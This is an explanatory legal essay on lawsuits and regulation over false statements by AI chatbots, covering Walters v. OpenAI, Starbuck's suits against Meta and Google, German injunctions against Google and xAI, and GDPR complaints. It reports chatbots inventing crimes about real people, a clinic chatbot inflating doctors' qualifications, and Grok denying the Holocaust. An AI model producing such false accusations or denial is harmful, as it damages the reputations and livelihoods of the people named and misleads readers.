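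Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. ChatGPT had replied that it could not open the link, and later that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit. OpenAI had also warned him, in its terms of use and in a line below the text box, that ChatGPT could make errors. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he had the real complaint to compare with its answers. Cason added that the accusation was not defamatory because Riehl did not believe it.

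Riehl's state of mind was a little less clear than this suggests. He testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in nonpublic files, a possibility OpenAI addresses in a footnote to its brief. He also searched for that lawsuit. A reader who did not have the complaint or know Walters might well have believed the reply.

To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and that OpenAI had done less. He offered no evidence on either point and did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. Judge Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence.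 She also classed Walters as a public figure on gun rights, partly because of his large radio audience, so he had to prove more than negligence. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew or suspected that the reply was false.

Walters admitted under oath that he had suffered no harm and was not seeking compensation. Cason held that this rebutted any presumption of harm. Walters could not get punitive damages either, because he had not proved actual malice and had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires. OpenAI's brief quotes him celebrating the "massive publicity" the case had brought him. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer told reporters they were considering their options, but Tedone's July 2026 review of the case mentions no appeal.

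Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), thought Walters's case against OpenAI was so weak that other courts could learn little from it. He also saw a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, since a leading company largely sets those standards itself. Smaller companies might find them harder to meet. A claimant with their own expert could still argue that the whole industry takes too little care, which Walters did not try to prove.

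### Do warnings defeat the claim?

Google has made a similar argument in a federal case in Illinois. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that the company told the judge in January 2026 that AI Overviews could not have defamed a man, because the disclaimers meant that ordinary users would not believe the overviews conveyed facts. If courts accept this generally, a company could avoid liability under American defamation law by adding a disclaimer. Goldman notes that lawsuits over chatbot errors would then be pointless.

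Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters responded by calling OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits to not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. Defamation law does not normally excuse a gossip for admitting this. AEI, an American think tank, published the opposing argument that the Walters judgment encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. This is a fair point, since a company would have less reason to warn users if courts ignored its warnings.

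It would make sense to distinguish specific warnings from general ones. Riehl learned that ChatGPT could not open the document he had asked about, so he had a specific reason to distrust the summary. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes appears with every answer, so it doesn't help a reader tell which answers are false. Companies also advertise chatbots as a way to find things out. Tedone doubts that warnings will remain effective as people come to trust chatbots more, and a German court has already rejected Google's reliance on warnings.

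### Starbuck v. Meta and Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In August 2024, while he was targeting the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, a dealership attacked him by posting a screenshot from Meta's chatbot. Fortune reports that this was how he discovered the chatbot's false claims about him, including that he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He sued Meta in April 2025. According to The Daily Signal, an outlet sympathetic to him, Meta had tried to fix the problem, but its voice feature later said that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and had promoted Holocaust denial. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on whether Meta had defamed him. He went on to advise the company on AI bias.

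Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His *Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of spreading lies about him through its AI products for nearly two years. The judge's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four of the statements put him at the Capitol riot. Google did not argue that any of the 22 was true.

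Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) links the case to Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, but all 22 statements came after Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Bard matters mainly because of the warnings Google received. In December 2023, Starbuck complained publicly on X that Bard had falsely tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements.

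Google asked Judge Meghan Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. On publication, it said he had not identified who received the statements or in what circumstances. An opinion piece hostile to Google (Mind Matters, 2025) quotes the company's argument that he "himself elicited at least some" of the statements. The piece treats this as blaming the victim, but Google has a point if nobody else read those statements.

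Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received the statements, and that two other people had approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also said that the AI had "admitted" to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe that the AI constantly lied about him and then to trust it on this number. Adams held that the number could be right, and that this was enough at this stage. The number is more likely another hallucination, since a chatbot does not normally have access to records of what it told other users.

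Google relied on the Walters judgment, but Adams distinguished it. Cason had ruled with evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw, and Adams had no such evidence. Delaware law also does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement. Google asked Adams to consider its disclaimers anyway, but she declined because she could not tell which users had seen which warnings.

In the dispute over actual malice, Starbuck said that Google's AI had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagreed politically. Google blamed manipulative prompts. Adams considered the possibility that the AI could examine its own programming and had described it accurately, which would mean that Google had harmed Starbuck deliberately. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not reject it before the parties had exchanged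 evidence.

The chatbot's confession is weak evidence by itself. A language model can make up its makers' motives just as it can make up a criminal record, and it has no obvious source of information about what executives intended. Emails or training instructions aimed at conservatives would be far stronger evidence, if Starbuck's lawyers found any. Without them, a jury would have to accept that the chatbot's account of Google was accurate even though its 22 stories about Starbuck were made up.

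His letters of complaint to Google are better evidence. Adams had not seen them, but she thought they might have described the same false statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who might have chosen not to correct the problem even though they could. She also noted that courts can treat invented sources as a sign of actual malice, and Starbuck says Google's AI invented sources for its claims.

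Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applied and did not let courts presume harm. Adams found that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm, and Starbuck had described his fear of attacks on himself and his family. Because his claim survived under either state's law, she did not have to choose between them.

### What a refusal to dismiss decides

Adams denied Google's motion in full on 24 July 2026, but she did not find that Google had defamed anyone. She had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and ask whether he could conceivably win, a looser test than the plausibility federal courts require. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the ruling, describes Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive. Google had accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams took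 no position on whether such a claim is legally viable.

The ruling still helps Starbuck because the next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses must answer questions under oath. He may learn who read his letters and what they did about them. Google can ask for the names of the two people who approached him, and his lawyer conceded that finding them is "probably our problem at that stage". Discovery is expensive and can be embarrassing, which gives a defendant a reason to settle even a case it expects to win. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, but he lost after the evidence was gathered.

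### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had learned through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River, whose legal name is LTL LED, sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, blaming Google's AI Overviews for the claims. Wolf River says none of the pages Google cited contained them.

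The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one Wolf River customer who ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google had shown, even though Wolf River's chief executive said it was false. Eugene Volokh, the law professor behind the blog, considers the case much stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River appears to be a private company rather than a public figure, so it can probably win by proving negligence, and it seems to have evidence of lost money.

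The amount of damages may be harder to prove. Wolf River said it lost $24.7 million in 2024, or about 165 contracts at $150,000 each, and later put its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google will presumably ask how many customers saw the AI Overview and how many left for other reasons.

Google tried to move the case to federal court, where judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases. It had 30 days to do so after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. Wolf River had included the $24.7 million figure in a letter that came with the lawsuit on 14 March 2025, but Google did not try to move the case until 9 June. A federal judge therefore sent it back to state court on 9 January 2026. That decision did not address the defamation claim, and no ruling on the merits appears to have followed.

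### What should count as fault?

Volokh suggests looking at what people at the company did after they learned of the problem. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) discusses Starbuck's claim that Google kept publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers knew about them. Volokh thinks a court might accept this as actual malice by the company, which would fit the usual focus on what the defendant knew about the particular statement.

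A chatbot can replace one falsehood with another. Google could not have learned from a letter about the Capitol riot that its AI was about to invent a shooting. A company also cannot always remove a false claim completely, as Meta apparently found. If one letter made a company liable for every later variation, however hard it tried to prevent them, the company would face something close to strict liability. A court could avoid this by limiting liability to the claims described in the letter and by treating a serious but unsuccessful fix differently from doing nothing. American courts have not yet said how much a company must do.

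Notice also comes too late for some victims. Wolf River says it was losing customers before it discovered why. People who never find out what a chatbot says about them cannot complain. If every complaint created a risk of liability, companies would also be tempted to block true statements, since blocking a name is easier than investigating whether the person committed fraud.

A claimant could instead argue that the company designed its product badly. Wolf River might say that Google should have checked whether the linked pages supported the summary before displaying it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) celebrates a ruling that let a family argue that Character.AI's language model was a defective product. The project represents the family, whose lawsuit concerned a teenager's death rather than anyone's reputation. Product liability law deals mainly with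 physical injury, so extending it to defamation would be a big step.

Strict liability is again the worry, because every language model makes some false statements and a court might call each one a defect. But a claimant would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. Failing to check the linked pages looks careless if checking would have been cheap and effective, but the claimant should lose if no such check was feasible. In practice this test is very similar to negligence, so it suits a private company such as Wolf River better than a public figure such as Starbuck. The Supreme Court held in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) that a public figure cannot avoid the actual malice rule by suing over the same kind of publication for emotional distress. Courts would probably be just as suspicious of a libel claim presented as a product defect claim.

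Walters's theory, that releasing an unreliable chatbot is itself negligent, is the weakest of these. Every developer knows that its model will make mistakes, so under this theory all of them would be negligent, and none would have a reason to be more careful than the others. A narrower version is more convincing. Suppose a company's own tests showed that a feature often confused people with the same name, and the company launched it anyway without an available safeguard. The company would then be at fault for a specific decision that a more careful company would not have made.

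Even so, an innocent victim may go uncompensated. A private person may be unable to afford the experts needed to prove negligence, and a public figure harmed before anyone at the company knew of the problem will usually have no claim. Defenders of the fault requirement can reply that American law already accepts uncompensated harm when a newspaper makes an honest mistake about a senator. The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper can print a correction for the same readers, while a chatbot company may struggle to reach the users who saw the false answer.

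### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects both the company that offers a chatbot and people's right to receive information. A company can therefore argue that heavy damages would hurt its users. The safest response to a politician's lawsuit would be to make the chatbot refuse every question about that politician, even those about real convictions. Cason had a related concern when she rejected Walters's theory of negligent release, under which OpenAI could not have operated ChatGPT without facing liability for any mistake.

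American courts have long used early dismissal to protect speakers from weak libel suits. Adams quotes a federal appeals court that wanted to give reporters and commentators "breathing room", but she found that Delaware law did not impose a higher pleading standard on defamation complaints. A company in Google's position may therefore have to go through discovery before its First Amendment arguments can succeed.

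Claimants can reply that the First Amendment has never fully protected false and damaging statements of fact. The Supreme Court created the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) so that fear of lawsuits would not stop people from criticising officials. Nobody at Google was trying to tell the public that Starbuck had shot a man, so making the company stop would not suppress any message of its own. In the Character.AI case, the judge was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The argument has since spread beyond defamation. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband is arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit.

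The companies' position is somewhat awkward. To defeat a defamation claim, they say that nobody should take a chatbot's answers as fact, but the case for protecting those answers rests largely on their value as information. The two arguments do not strictly contradict each other, since the First Amendment also protects fiction. Still, it is hard to see why a company should get more protection for text that nobody checked than a newspaper gets for a reporter's work. Applying the usual fault rules to both would avoid this disparity and still leave room for honest mistakes. Claimants who sue in a country with stricter libel laws may find a victory there of limited use, because the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal statute, generally stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

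## How have courts outside the United States decided?

German courts have mostly held companies responsible for their chatbots' false statements. Between September 2025 and September 2026, courts in Hamburg, Hamm, Munich and Aachen each ordered a company to stop making such statements. A court in Frankfurt left open whether Google's AI Overviews are Google's own statements, and a court in Berlin decided in a trade mark case that they are not. Most of these are interim orders, which a court can grant quickly on limited evidence. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, does not appear to have ruled on a chatbot yet.

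The German claimants had an easier task than Walters or Starbuck, largely because they sought injunctions rather than damages.

### Why an injunction requires no fault

German law gives everyone a general right of personality, which includes protection of their reputation. Associations and companies have a narrower version that protects their public standing. Someone whose right is violated can ask a court to order the person responsible to stop, even if that person made an honest mistake. Damages are harder to get because they require intent or negligence.

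German lawyers call the person responsible a *Störer*, or interferer. LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court's judgment on AI Overviews, explains that a direct interferer causes the harm through its own conduct, while an indirect interferer willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes. A newspaper that prints a false accusation is a direct interferer. A search engine that links to the article is normally an indirect one and has to act only after someone tells it about a specific violation that is obvious at first glance.

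A website can become directly responsible for other people's words if it adopts them as its own. Courts ask whether a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the company had taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice has told lower courts to be cautious about reaching that conclusion.

The rules of proof help claimants too. If a factual claim damages someone's reputation, the person who made it must show that it is true, as in England. In interim proceedings, a sworn statement can be enough evidence.

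### Campact v. xAI

Campact is a German association that runs political campaigns. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a German-speaking user on X with a list of organisations that it said relied heavily on state funding. According to the list, a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Grok cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. In fact, private donations fund Campact's work, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* explains.

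LG Hamburg (2025), a Hamburg regional court order, granted Campact an interim injunction against xAI on 23 September 2025 without a hearing. The judges thought the claim that Campact received public funding harmed its reputation in this context, although such funding is not shameful. xAI therefore had to show that the claim was true. It had an opportunity to respond but did not address this point, so the court treated the claim as false.

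The court saw no reason to think that users of X would take Grok's posts less seriously because an AI wrote them. The judges expected people to give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them to users as based on facts. This put xAI in the opposite position from OpenAI, which benefited in the Walters case from having warned users about errors.

The Regional Court of Hamburg explained in two sentences that xAI was responsible because it ran the Grok account and, by presenting the posts there, had at any rate adopted them as its own. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* points out that the court could apply ordinary media law because Grok had published the statement. The reasoning fits a private conversation less well, because the company does not present the reply on a public account.

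The order is weak authority because xAI did not contest the facts and the judges did not discuss how Grok works or whether it resembles a search engine. heise online reported that the main proceedings were still pending. When heise online tested Grok after the order, the chatbot correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact.

### What Google told people about two publishers

The Munich case was contested. The claimants were a publishing house that runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24 and a related company that publishes books and magazines about technology and history. In January 2026, when anyone typed the shop's name into Google, it automatically suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche", meaning scam. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and said Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices.

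Two overviews, six days apart, accused the business of luring customers into subscriptions, billing them after supposed telephone calls and changing its name to avoid detection. One advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to consider hiring a lawyer. The main source was a law firm's warning about a different company. Google linked to no page that connected the publishers with that company.

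The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious company.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, so it could at most be an indirect interferer. It said the letters had not revealed an obvious violation, partly because it could not check the connection with the other company. It also submitted bad customer reviews of the publishers, some complaining of undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service.

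### Why the overview was Google's own statement

On 28 May 2026 the court held that Google was a direct interferer. A normal search result is a link, perhaps with a short extract. The overview was a newly worded answer, with the accusations grouped under its own headings and advice on what readers should do. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the answer to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms.

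LG München I banned Google's hallucinated claims and also some that had a basis in the customer reviews, such as the claim that the shop failed to unlock digital content that people had paid for. Google had made these claims its own by rewriting them, and it could not prove them true by pointing to anonymous reviews. A company that accurately summarises a false web page could therefore lose a similar case in Germany, whereas in the United States it would have a decent argument for immunity under Section 230.

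This is hard on Google, which cannot know whether a stranger's subscription worked. But a newspaper that printed the same accusation in its own words would also have to prove it. Google could have reported that some reviewers complained about missing content, which is much safer than saying that the shop withholds it.

Calling a business "dubious" is partly a matter of judgement, and German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions. The judges still banned this one, mainly because it rested on the invented connection with the other company. They accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave this little weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's conviction. heise online went further in its report on Campact, stating that xAI could not rely on freedom of expression at all.

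### Earlier rulings on search results and autocomplete

Google's best argument relied on a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice that a search engine does not have to check whether pages are lawful before listing them. Search engines have no dealings with the people who write the pages, so they cannot easily investigate a complaint. People also need search engines because there is so much material online, and a general duty to check it all could put the search engines out of business.

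LG München I thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors. People can also navigate the internet with ordinary links, so the overviews are convenient but not essential. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI search impossible, but offered no evidence.

The argument about checking is convincing for invented claims. Anyone who compared the overview with the law firm's warning would have noticed that the warning concerned another company. The argument is less convincing for claims taken from reviews, because comparing the two shows only whether the summary matches the review, and the review itself may be false.

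The 2013 ruling on autocomplete was a closer precedent. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was responsible in principle for the search terms its software suggested, since its own program created them, but that Google normally had to act only once it knew about a possible violation. The Munich judges considered their case different because an overview answers the question that autocomplete only suggests. The suggestion "Verlagshaus24 scam" might make someone suspicious, but the answer "Yes, Verlagshaus24 is known for dubious practices" confirms the suspicion.

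### Source links, cautious users and the gap in protection

Google argued that users could see the source links, understood that the summary relied on other people's pages, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement is not lawful just because the reader could have looked up the truth. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. Many people read only the front page, so a publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it.

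An overview is also a complete answer, and the judges found nothing in these two to suggest they might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. A prominent warning might therefore help Google a little in a future case, but it would probably not be enough, because the court's comparison with headlines applies whether or not readers have been warned.

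The court thought there was another reason to hold Google directly responsible. If Google only had to remove obviously unlawful overviews, some victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because it had never mentioned them, and under that rule they could not have forced Google to act if the falsehood became clear only after some investigation. The court also rejected Google's reliance on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the DSA.

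### Does someone have to complain first?

The court said that one might consider requiring a company to check an overview only after somebody reports that it may be unlawful. It left that question open because the publishers had reported theirs by email and through Google's form. It rejected the idea that Google could ignore complaints unless the violation was obvious.

Whether a person must complain before suing matters a great deal to companies. If no complaint is necessary, a person who finds a false claim could go straight to court, and Google might have to pay the legal costs even if it would have fixed the problem the same day. If a complaint must come first, Google would have a chance to correct the overview, but it would still have to investigate properly. For an ordinary search result, it has to do so only if the violation is obvious.

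A rule requiring a complaint fits poorly with the rest of the judgment. A newspaper cannot normally avoid an injunction by saying that nobody had complained about its article. However, unlike a newspaper, which chooses the articles it prints, Google cannot read every overview before a user sees it. A later court could reasonably treat the overview as Google's own statement and still give the company a short time to correct it.

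### What the Munich injunction covers

The order lists eight claims that Google must not make about the publishing house and seven about the related company. It paraphrases the accusations and ties them to the two overviews, which it reproduces as pictures, so an overview that made the same accusation in slightly different words would probably break the order too. The court declined to limit the injunction to Germany.

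The publishers lost on two of the statements they challenged. The first was that they worked with a debt collection agency. Many respectable businesses do, so the publishers had to prove the statement false, and they did not. The second was that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and used debt collectors. The judges said neither overview contained this statement. That is a little odd, because one overview ends by warning of a well-known scheme that does exactly this, though grammatically the warning is about the scheme and not the publishers.

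Google pointed out that the original text had already disappeared. This did not help, because Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims and could not rule out that its software would produce them again. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000, and the court can jail managers for up to six months if the company does not pay.

German courts can order a company to stop repeating a claim without considering whether the company was careless, but they punish only culpable breaches of the injunction. Google would therefore have a defence if it had taken serious precautions and the claim still reappeared.

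*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that the judgment was not yet final and that Google would appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to have followed.

### A doctor and the wrong professor

The regional court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to Google's AI Mode, a part of Google Search that generates longer answers to users' questions. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. On 28 August 2026, a colleague alerted a doctor to AI Mode's answers about him. When someone searched for his name with the German word for suspension from work, the answer stated that his employer had suspended him, that a court had convicted him of a crime and that he had been in several employment disputes. All of this concerned another former professor.

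The doctor complained the same day, and Google replied that it would not act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not help either. The court granted an injunction on 24 September, less than four weeks after he learned of the problem. The judges had the doctor's sworn statement, and they also happened to know that the criminal case concerned someone else.

They thought Google could easily have checked the claims. If it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, they wrote, the AI would have identified the claims as false. That may well be true here, since the system could have searched again and distinguished the two professors. But this method is risky in general, because a chatbot may simply agree with whoever is complaining. A professor with a real conviction could use the same objection to get a true report removed. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested,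 is a better test.

Google had received two complaints and had refused to do anything, so the Aachen order also does not show that a company is liable before it receives a complaint.

### A clinic's chatbot

Businesses that use somebody else's technology can be responsible too. On 12 May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. According to the judgment, the clinic's website chatbot described both men as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither has. When asked for their exact title, the chatbot gave one that does not exist.

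These falsehoods flattered the men, so this was not a defamation case. The association relied on a law against misleading customers. But the clinic made arguments that any company with a chatbot might make. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on accurate material from the clinic.

The court replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control its behavior. After receiving a warning letter, the clinic had switched the chatbot off, told it to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that removed the German word for specialist. If it could take these steps in April 2025, it could have taken them before launching the chatbot. Patients were bound to ask about their surgeon's qualifications.

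The judges compared the chatbot with an online contract generator, whose output the Federal Court of Justice had treated as the conduct of the business offering it. They acknowledged that the generator, unlike the chatbot, assembled text that people had written in advance, but thought this made no difference because nobody had approved the finished contracts individually either.

The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court found no evidence for this and thought that many customers trust computers more than people. It added that the clinic would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted them. The court did not decide whether a business is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

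The Hamm ruling suggests that a business that can instruct its chatbot and filter the answers cannot easily blame the underlying model. The ruling demands more of businesses on obvious questions than on obscure ones. For example, a clinic should test what its chatbot says about its surgeons, but it could hardly predict that the chatbot would say a local mayor had committed fraud.

The court allowed the clinic to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects that court to revisit the question of responsibility. But a decision might not settle the position of Google or xAI, because the rules on indirect interferers still apply to personality rights. They no longer apply to unfair competition, which is one reason the Hamm judges rejected the clinic's reliance on the 2013 autocomplete ruling.

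### The Frankfurt and Berlin rulings

The Hamburg, Munich and Hamm rulings support Vetrugno's view that the German rulings are converging on the same answer, but the Frankfurt and Berlin rulings fit it less well.

The Frankfurt case began when a group of doctors objected to a Google AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the overview wrongly described surgeons as cutting off the hidden part of the penis and moving it outwards. The overview contained no accusations against the doctors, so they relied on competition law. They argued that Google was abusing its market power because people read the false summary and no longer visited the doctors' websites.

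A German regional court dismissed the doctors' lawsuit over a Google AI overview on 10 September 2025. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the court found the summary "ultimately not false" when read in its complete context. The court thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct another business in a more serious case, especially if it concerned health. Because the doctors lost, the judges did not decide whether the overview was Google's own statement or a collection of other people's information.

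The Frankfurt result is compatible with the Munich judgment because the context in Frankfurt made the mistake less serious. The Munich overviews got worse as the user read on, and the user had to open other pages to discover that the main accusation was wrong.

The Berlin ruling is harder to reconcile with the one from Munich. A perfume company objected when Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode recommended cheap imitations of its products and named its trade marks. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) refused the company an injunction. The court held that Google did not present the answers as its own content, because a reasonable user would see them as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write anything itself.

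The Berlin judges also said that Google did not control the content of the answers, because this depended on what other people had published and which patterns the AI recognised. The Munich judges had reached the opposite conclusion about the same feature, reasoning that only Google could influence the algorithms.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two decisions do not necessarily contradict each other. The perfume company had to show that Google was using the trade marks in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. The answers in the perfume case also stayed close to the linked pages, whereas the Munich overviews included an invented connection and advice.

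This explains the different results, but the two courts still disagree about what users expect and how much control Google has. The Berlin view makes sense if a web page actually says that one perfume smells like another, but it cannot explain who is responsible for an accusation that nobody published. The Munich reasoning is therefore stronger for defamation, at least when the chatbot has made something up. The Federal Court of Justice may prefer the Berlin view for accurate summaries.

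### An illustrator in Sydney

In Australia, Google's AI summary made a mistake much like the one in Aachen. UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that a newspaper illustrator drew a picture in 2025 for a *Sydney Morning Herald* story about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old girl who disappeared in 1970. A politician had named her alleged murderer under parliamentary privilege. The newspaper credited the illustrator, and Google's AI summary then named the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google corrected the error quickly, and the article does not mention a lawsuit.

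In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), Australia's highest court held that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it in search results. That ruling may not protect an AI summary like this one, because here the newspaper had not accused the illustrator of anything. As in the Munich case, the accusation first appeared in Google's text.

ChatGPT made a similar error about Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, when it described him as a culprit although he was the whistleblower. In both cases the person's name did appear in reports of the crime, but the software got their role wrong. A company that checks only whether a name appears in a source would miss this type of error.

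### The duty of accuracy under the GDPR

People in Europe can also complain that a chatbot has processed their personal data inaccurately. The Munich publishers could not do this because they are companies. Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

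noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, relied on the duty of accuracy when it complained about OpenAI to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. The complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly named his home town and the number and sex of his children.

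Holmen would have had trouble proving publication in a defamation case because he had asked the question himself, but the GDPR does not require publication. He also did not have to prove that OpenAI was negligent or that he had lost money, though a claim for compensation under the GDPR requires some damage. noyb argued that a warning about possible mistakes does not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy.

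noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the false output and adjust its model. It is unclear what OpenAI should correct, since the model may hold no separate record of the claim that Holmen is a murderer. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it began searching the web for information about people. noyb replied that the false information might still be in the model.

It seems most sensible to apply the duty to what the chatbot tells people. If ChatGPT reliably stops calling Holmen a murderer, he has most of what he needs, whatever remains in the model. Because the duty is to take "every reasonable step", a company like OpenAI could argue that it cannot prevent every first mistake, but it would have much more difficulty defending one it had known about for months.

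A complaint to a regulator costs little and can lead to a fine. The maximum for breaking the GDPR's basic principles is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the regulator decides how to investigate, and cross-border cases can take years. A person who needs a false accusation removed quickly may do better in a German court, where the Aachen doctor got his injunction nine days after his lawyer's letter.

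## What can a government do when a chatbot breaks its insult or hate speech laws?

A government can order particular replies removed, block the whole chatbot, prosecute the people behind it, or make companies test their models before release. Removing replies has been the easiest. Turkey has blocked dozens of Grok's posts since 2025, and French judges are investigating X, partly because Grok denied the Holocaust. But no court appears to have convicted anyone at a chatbot company of insult or hate speech. These crimes generally require intent, and nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words.

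### The offences and their penalties

Turkey, Germany, France and Thailand punish different kinds of speech, and their maximum prison terms range from one year to fifteen.

| Country | Offence | Provision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Insulting the president | Penal Code, Article 299 | One to four years in prison, and more if the insult is public |
| Turkey | Publicly insulting the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder | Law No. 5816, Article 1 | One to three years |
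| Turkey | Publicly degrading the religious values of part of the population, if this could disturb public peace | Penal Code, Article 216(3) | Six months to one year |
| Germany | Insult | Criminal Code, Section 185 | A fine or up to one year, or up to two years if public |
| Germany | Publicly insulting a politician in a way that could seriously hamper their work | Criminal Code, Section 188 | A fine or up to three years |
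| Germany | Inciting hatred against an ethnic, religious or similar group | Criminal Code, Section 130(1) | Three months to five years |
| Germany | Denying the Holocaust in public or at a meeting | Criminal Code, Section 130(3) | A fine or up to five years |
| France | Denying crimes against humanity | Press Law of 1881, Article 24 bis | Up to one year and a €45,000 fine |
| Thailand | Defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent | Criminal Code, Section 112 | Three to fifteen years |

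Thai courts add up the sentences for separate posts, and in 2024 an appeal court gave one man 50 years in prison for his Facebook posts. Most insult and hate speech offences require a public statement or are more serious when the statement is public.

### Are these laws legitimate?

The Turkish government says its law protects the dignity of the president's office, while critics say the authorities often use it to stifle dissent, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Thai governments have argued that Section 112 protects the king's reputation much as libel law protects everyone else's. That comparison fits Turkey poorly because Article 125 of its Penal Code already protects everyone from insult, with a sentence of three months to two years. Article 299 gives the country's most powerful politician more protection than an ordinary citizen gets.

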